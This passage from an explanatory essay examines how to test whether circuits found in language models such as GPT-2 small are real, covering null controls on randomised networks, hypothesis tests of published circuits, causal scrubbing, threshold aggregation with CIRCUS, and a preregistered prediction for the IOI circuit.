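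All three methods came much closer to the original output when they searched the trained network than when they searched the reset one, so they were responding to something the model had learned. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made progress on the reset network when they replaced removed parts with zeros, and Subnetwork Probing still made some progress when it used activations from corrupted prompts instead. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. They do not report the same problem for ACDC, which trains no mask.

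The reset network is not a perfect null, because reordering these weights leaves other trained weights unchanged, such as the vectors that encode tokens. Some of the progress may therefore reflect what the network learned in training, such as which words tend to follow each other. The control also compares scores across circuit sizes, so it does not measure how often a search would pass a particular threshold by chance.

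### What selection alone can build

Choosing which parts of a network to keep can produce a behaviour that the network never learned. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) showed this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They took a large image classifier with random weights, a Wide ResNet-50, and searched for a subnetwork that performed well without changing any weight. The one they found was smaller than a ResNet-34, a standard classifier, and matched the accuracy of a ResNet-34 trained normally on the ImageNet collection of photographs. As random networks became wider and deeper, their best subnetworks approached the accuracy of trained networks.

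Transformers can behave similarly. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built each layer of a transformer by applying a different mask to the same layer of random weights. The masked transformer scored 29.45 on a standard translation test using BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. With token vectors from a trained model, it scored 34.14, or 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

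Optimizing a mask is a form of training, even though the model's weights stay fixed. A thousand on–off switches allow about 10³⁰¹ combinations, and gradient descent can search them efficiently.

How far this applies to circuits is uncertain. Shen and colleagues masked individual weights, of which GPT-2 small has about 124 million, whereas a circuit search on that model has only about 32,500 edges to switch. A mask over edges has much less freedom, so it may be unable to build much in a random network. The analyst can check by training the same kind of mask on the same architecture with random weights, a control missing from Chen and colleagues' main experiments.

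### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks face a similar problem, since many of their methods return plausible explanations even for random networks. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against an explicit alternative. For the test, the analyst applies the whole method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised versions of it, and calculates

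$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 randomised networks score as high as the trained one, $\hat{p} = 4/101$, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that read information from a model's activations. It uses 100 randomised networks in each experiment.

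| Information | Model | What the researchers randomised | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | The whole model | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | The whole model | Middle layers |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | Everything after the token vectors | Final layers |

On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. An analyst who compared the probe only with guessing would have reported that BERT represents sentiment in every layer.

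The location experiment shows why the choice of null matters. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and about 38% was still readable after random layers had processed them. By keeping the token vectors, the researchers could measure what the later layers add. If they had randomised those vectors too, they would have tested whether the model contains any learned geography.

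These experiments do not involve circuits. If the test were applied to circuits, a circuit could be highly faithful to the random network's own output for a trivial reason. A random network may give almost the same output for every prompt, and even a nearly empty circuit could reproduce that. Scoring each circuit by whether it performs the task, or by how closely it matches the trained model, avoids this problem.

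Circuit searches also take more compute than probes. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits took about ten GPU hours each, so repeating the search on 20 randomised networks would add roughly 200 GPU hours per circuit.

Even a perfect null control doesn't determine which of several real circuits an analyst should report. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a system in which two components, A and B, each copy the same input bit, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If either component is set to zero, the other still reproduces the system's output on every input. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the two circuits are the same size and play identical roles.

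Intervening on single components does help. If the input is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the full system outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead makes the circuit with A alone fail in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. Adding tests can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but can never increase it. In a language model, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would separate the candidates.

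### Testing six published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) kept the trained network and tested circuits that other researchers had published. They designed five tests, three of them deliberately strict. In the table, a null hypothesis is a claim that the analyst rejects if the data provide enough evidence against it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the analyst |
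|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full model on about half of all prompts (40% to 60%) | Can't reject it |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's performance is unrelated to the full model's | Can't reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing a random extra edge does, at least 90% of the time | Can't reject it for any edge |
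| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Rejects it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejects it |

One test of minimality estimates the effect of a useless edge by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges. An original edge counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

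The six circuits included two from models compiled with Tracr, where the correct circuit is known. The results of the strict tests were:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
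| Greater than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The known circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict. The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from much smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

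Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes when the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, so using fewer prompts makes a pass more likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

Equivalence also doesn't depend on how large the differences are. A circuit that falls short of the model by 0.01 on every prompt fails. The invented circuit has logit differences of 7, 7, −1 and −1, while the model has 3 on every prompt, but it passes because it outperforms the model on half of them.

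The published circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. All four also passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they were drawn from the whole model.

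These results make it unlikely that the published circuits are arbitrary collections of edges. They are weaker evidence about whether a search would have found equally good circuits without a mechanism. If an analyst draws 20 random circuits and keeps the best, there is an 88% chance that it beats 90% of random circuits, and a real search considers far more than 20. It is fairer to compare a published circuit with the best one that the same search finds in a network with no mechanism, as in the reset-network experiment.

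Shi and colleagues also found that a null can give odd results under one type of ablation. When they replaced activations with those from contrast prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone on the IOI and greater-than tasks. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

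### What each commitment constrains

Null controls measure how easily a procedure succeeds, but an analyst could still choose among procedures after seeing which did well. Each of the following commitments limits a different part of that freedom.

| Commitment | What it constrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the specification in advance | Ablation, metric, prompts, units and stopping rule | The story, and which specification to fix |
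| Held-out prompts | Fitting quirks of the search prompts | The rest of the specification |
| Causal scrubbing | What information each part of the story may use | How specific the story is, and what score counts as a pass |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | What the story implies | Which prediction to test |
| Reporting stability | Presenting one result as if it were typical | Which settings to vary |
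| Combining circuits | Choosing one convenient setting | Whatever the settings have in common |

Psychologists often preregister their analyses by depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. Mahale preregistered his grid of specifications. But a dated plan proves less for circuits than for psychology experiments, because the model already exists and anyone can run it in private. An analyst could try a test on GPT-2 small in a few minutes, see that it works, and then register it. A stronger safeguard is to have someone else write the test prompts after the analyst submits the circuit, or to have the analyst register predictions about a model that hasn't been released yet.

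Testing on held-out prompts is the easiest commitment to make. Conmy and colleagues searched for an induction circuit on one set of prompts and reported the KL divergence on another. This test can't expose a flaw that affects both sets equally, such as the misleading direction in GPT-2 small's MLP block.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Suppose the explanation is that the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. Their output for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should then be interchangeable with their output for the same sentence with Anna and Peter in place of Mary and John. If swapping the outputs reduces the logit difference, the heads pass on something that the explanation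 omits.

A vague explanation can pass this test too easily. If the analyst claims only that a component matters, and not what it computes, they have to treat every input as different and can't swap any of them. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as causal scrubbing with explanations of this kind, so a high score for an ACDC circuit is no evidence about what its components compute. A pass is stronger evidence when more inputs are interchangeable under the explanation.

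Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of compute when the explanation is detailed, because the analyst may need a different input for each path through the circuit, and each path requires part of a model run. A circuit with three heads in each of four layers, each connected to every head in the next layer, has 81 paths, and one with eight such layers has 6,561.

### Combining circuits over many settings

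An analyst can report stability by listing how often each edge appears under different settings. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, goes further and builds a circuit from the edges that survive in all of them. The method starts with an attribution graph, which shows how strongly learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Two thresholds determine how many nodes and how many edges to keep. CIRCUS prunes the same graph with $B$ pairs of thresholds and gives each edge the score

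$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain } e}{B}$$

Parekh assigns edges that score 1 to the core, calls those that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 "contingent", and rejects the rest as noise.

Combining graphs from several settings adds nothing if each setting is stricter than the last, because every edge in the smallest graph then appears in all the others and the core is just the smallest graph. CIRCUS avoids this by pairing a strict node threshold with a lenient edge threshold, and vice versa.

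Parekh tested CIRCUS on short factual prompts, 50 with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B. Across nine threshold settings, pairs of pruned graphs of the same prompt had an average Jaccard overlap of about a third, so the choice of thresholds mattered considerably. The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that appeared in any graph, but it retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

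Activation patching gave some causal support. For each of 20 prompts, Parekh copied in activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Patching the core's nodes moved it by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched by influence. Patching every node that appeared in any graph moved it by 34.2.

The advantage over random edges was less consistent. The core retained more weight than an equal number of random edges on 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts with nine settings, but on only 20 with five. An analyst who uses CIRCUS to avoid choosing a single threshold still has to choose a set of thresholds, and that choice can affect the result.

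Parekh varied only the thresholds, so every pruned graph came from the same attribution graph, with the same prompt and the same way of estimating influence. In a grid of 25 settings, edges that survived every setting had about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one, which is unsurprising because the thresholds remove edges with little influence. The core shows which edges are safely above the cut-offs, but any errors in the estimates of influence carry over to every graph. Parekh also acknowledges that CIRCUS has no guaranteed limit on the share of false edges.

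### Keeping a public record

One team's commitments can't show that ten other teams tried the same idea and failed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers keep reviewing work after publication, posting replications, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results too small for a paper. Practices that prove useful there would become shared guidelines for auditing a study. The platform would also track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which other claims are affected if one of them turns out to be wrong.

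As first examples of guidelines for addressing problems with circuits, Lan and colleagues suggest that analysts should run a method on null baselines and check that it does worse there, report negative cases, and test whether activation patching results change with the choice of prompts. They want these to be minimum requirements that people can revise, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

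They point to precedents such as the reporting standard for microarray experiments in biology, but they have not tested their own platform. The platform would reduce the file-drawer problem only if researchers posted their failures, and they have little to gain by doing so. If everyone adopted the same poor ablation, common guidelines might make results easier to compare without making them more accurate.

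### A prediction for the IOI story

An analyst might believe that GPT-2 small finds the repeated name, discards it and outputs the other one. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so he gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", since "he" has to be John. But "Mary" is also the repeated name, so if the analyst is right, the model will wrongly output "John".

Before running the model, the analyst writes down the following plan:

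| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 400 prompts in this form, with different names and both name orders |
| Behaviour | The model scores "John" above "Mary" on at least 80% of prompts |
| Ablation | Replace the four S-inhibition heads' outputs at the last token with their means over 1,000 prompts in which a third person is thirsty |
| Metric | The score for "John" minus the score for "Mary", averaged over prompts |
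| Effect | The ablation reduces this difference by at least half, and by more than at least 95 of 100 random sets of four other heads from the same layers |
| Failure | Either the behaviour or the effect falls short |

The plan is hypothetical, and so are its thresholds. Its value comes from the fact that other plausible rules predict different results:

| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Discard the repeated name | "John" |
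| Choose the person who isn't the giver | "Mary" |
| Choose the first name | "John" on half the prompts |
| Avoid the most recent name | "John" |

If the model passed, the analyst would have good evidence against a rule based on grammar or on the order of the names. The ablation would add evidence that the S-inhibition heads contribute to the error, which the analyst would not expect if other parts of the model simply counted names. The random sets of heads test whether disrupting any four heads in those layers would have the same effect.

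Passing would not exclude the rule of avoiding the most recent name, which also fits all the standard IOI prompts. To test that rule, the analyst would need another template, such as one that mentions the unrepeated name last. Passing also would not show that the 26 heads are sufficient, that the S-inhibition heads transmit position rather than identity, or that the result would hold under another ablation.

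If the model preferred "John" on only 60% of prompts, this would count as a failure under the plan. The analyst might reply that the pronoun gave the model extra information, which could be true. But the story included no exception for pronouns, so the analyst would have to narrow it to sentences without them and test the narrower version on new prompts. The evidence from the 15 templates would still be valid.

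### Objections

One objection is that analysts can choose safe predictions. An analyst could predict that the IOI circuit will score above 80% on new names in the old templates, but almost any explanation of the same heads would predict that. Suppose a true explanation passes this test with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.90. For a reader who initially considers both equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the explanation is true from 0.5 to only 0.51. If the corresponding figures for the pronoun test are 0.80 and 0.10, a pass raises it to 0.89, even though a true explanation is more likely to fail the pronoun test than the first one. Writing down a prediction lets readers ask which rival explanations would have failed, but it doesn't make the test severe in Mayo's sense.

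Preregistration can also lock an analyst into a bad method. Someone who committed to zero ablation might later find good reasons to prefer mean ablation. They should be free to switch, as long as they report both results and explain the change. Running a pilot on a few templates before fixing the specification for the rest would catch many such problems.

Agreement across settings can reflect a shared bias. Nine thresholds applied to one attribution graph may be little more than a single test. Varying the ablation, the metric and the search method helps more, because the resulting tests are less likely to fail for the same reason. The analyst can also apply all the settings to randomised networks. If the circuits found there also share a core, some of the agreement comes from the method. Guarantees calculated directly from the weights would avoid the problem of ablations, but so far researchers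 have obtained them only for small networks.

The last objection is that exploration needs freedom, and critics of flexible analysis agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work that generates hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues think a new field benefits from starting without fixed standards. The commitments matter when a paper claims to have tested an idea. An analyst can usually explore on one set of prompts and test on another.

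Researchers have studied IOI in GPT-2 small so thoroughly that anyone who makes a prediction about it today already knows many of the results. For a well-known circuit, a prediction about a different model would be a better test, although the analyst would first need to say which parts of the explanation should carry over.
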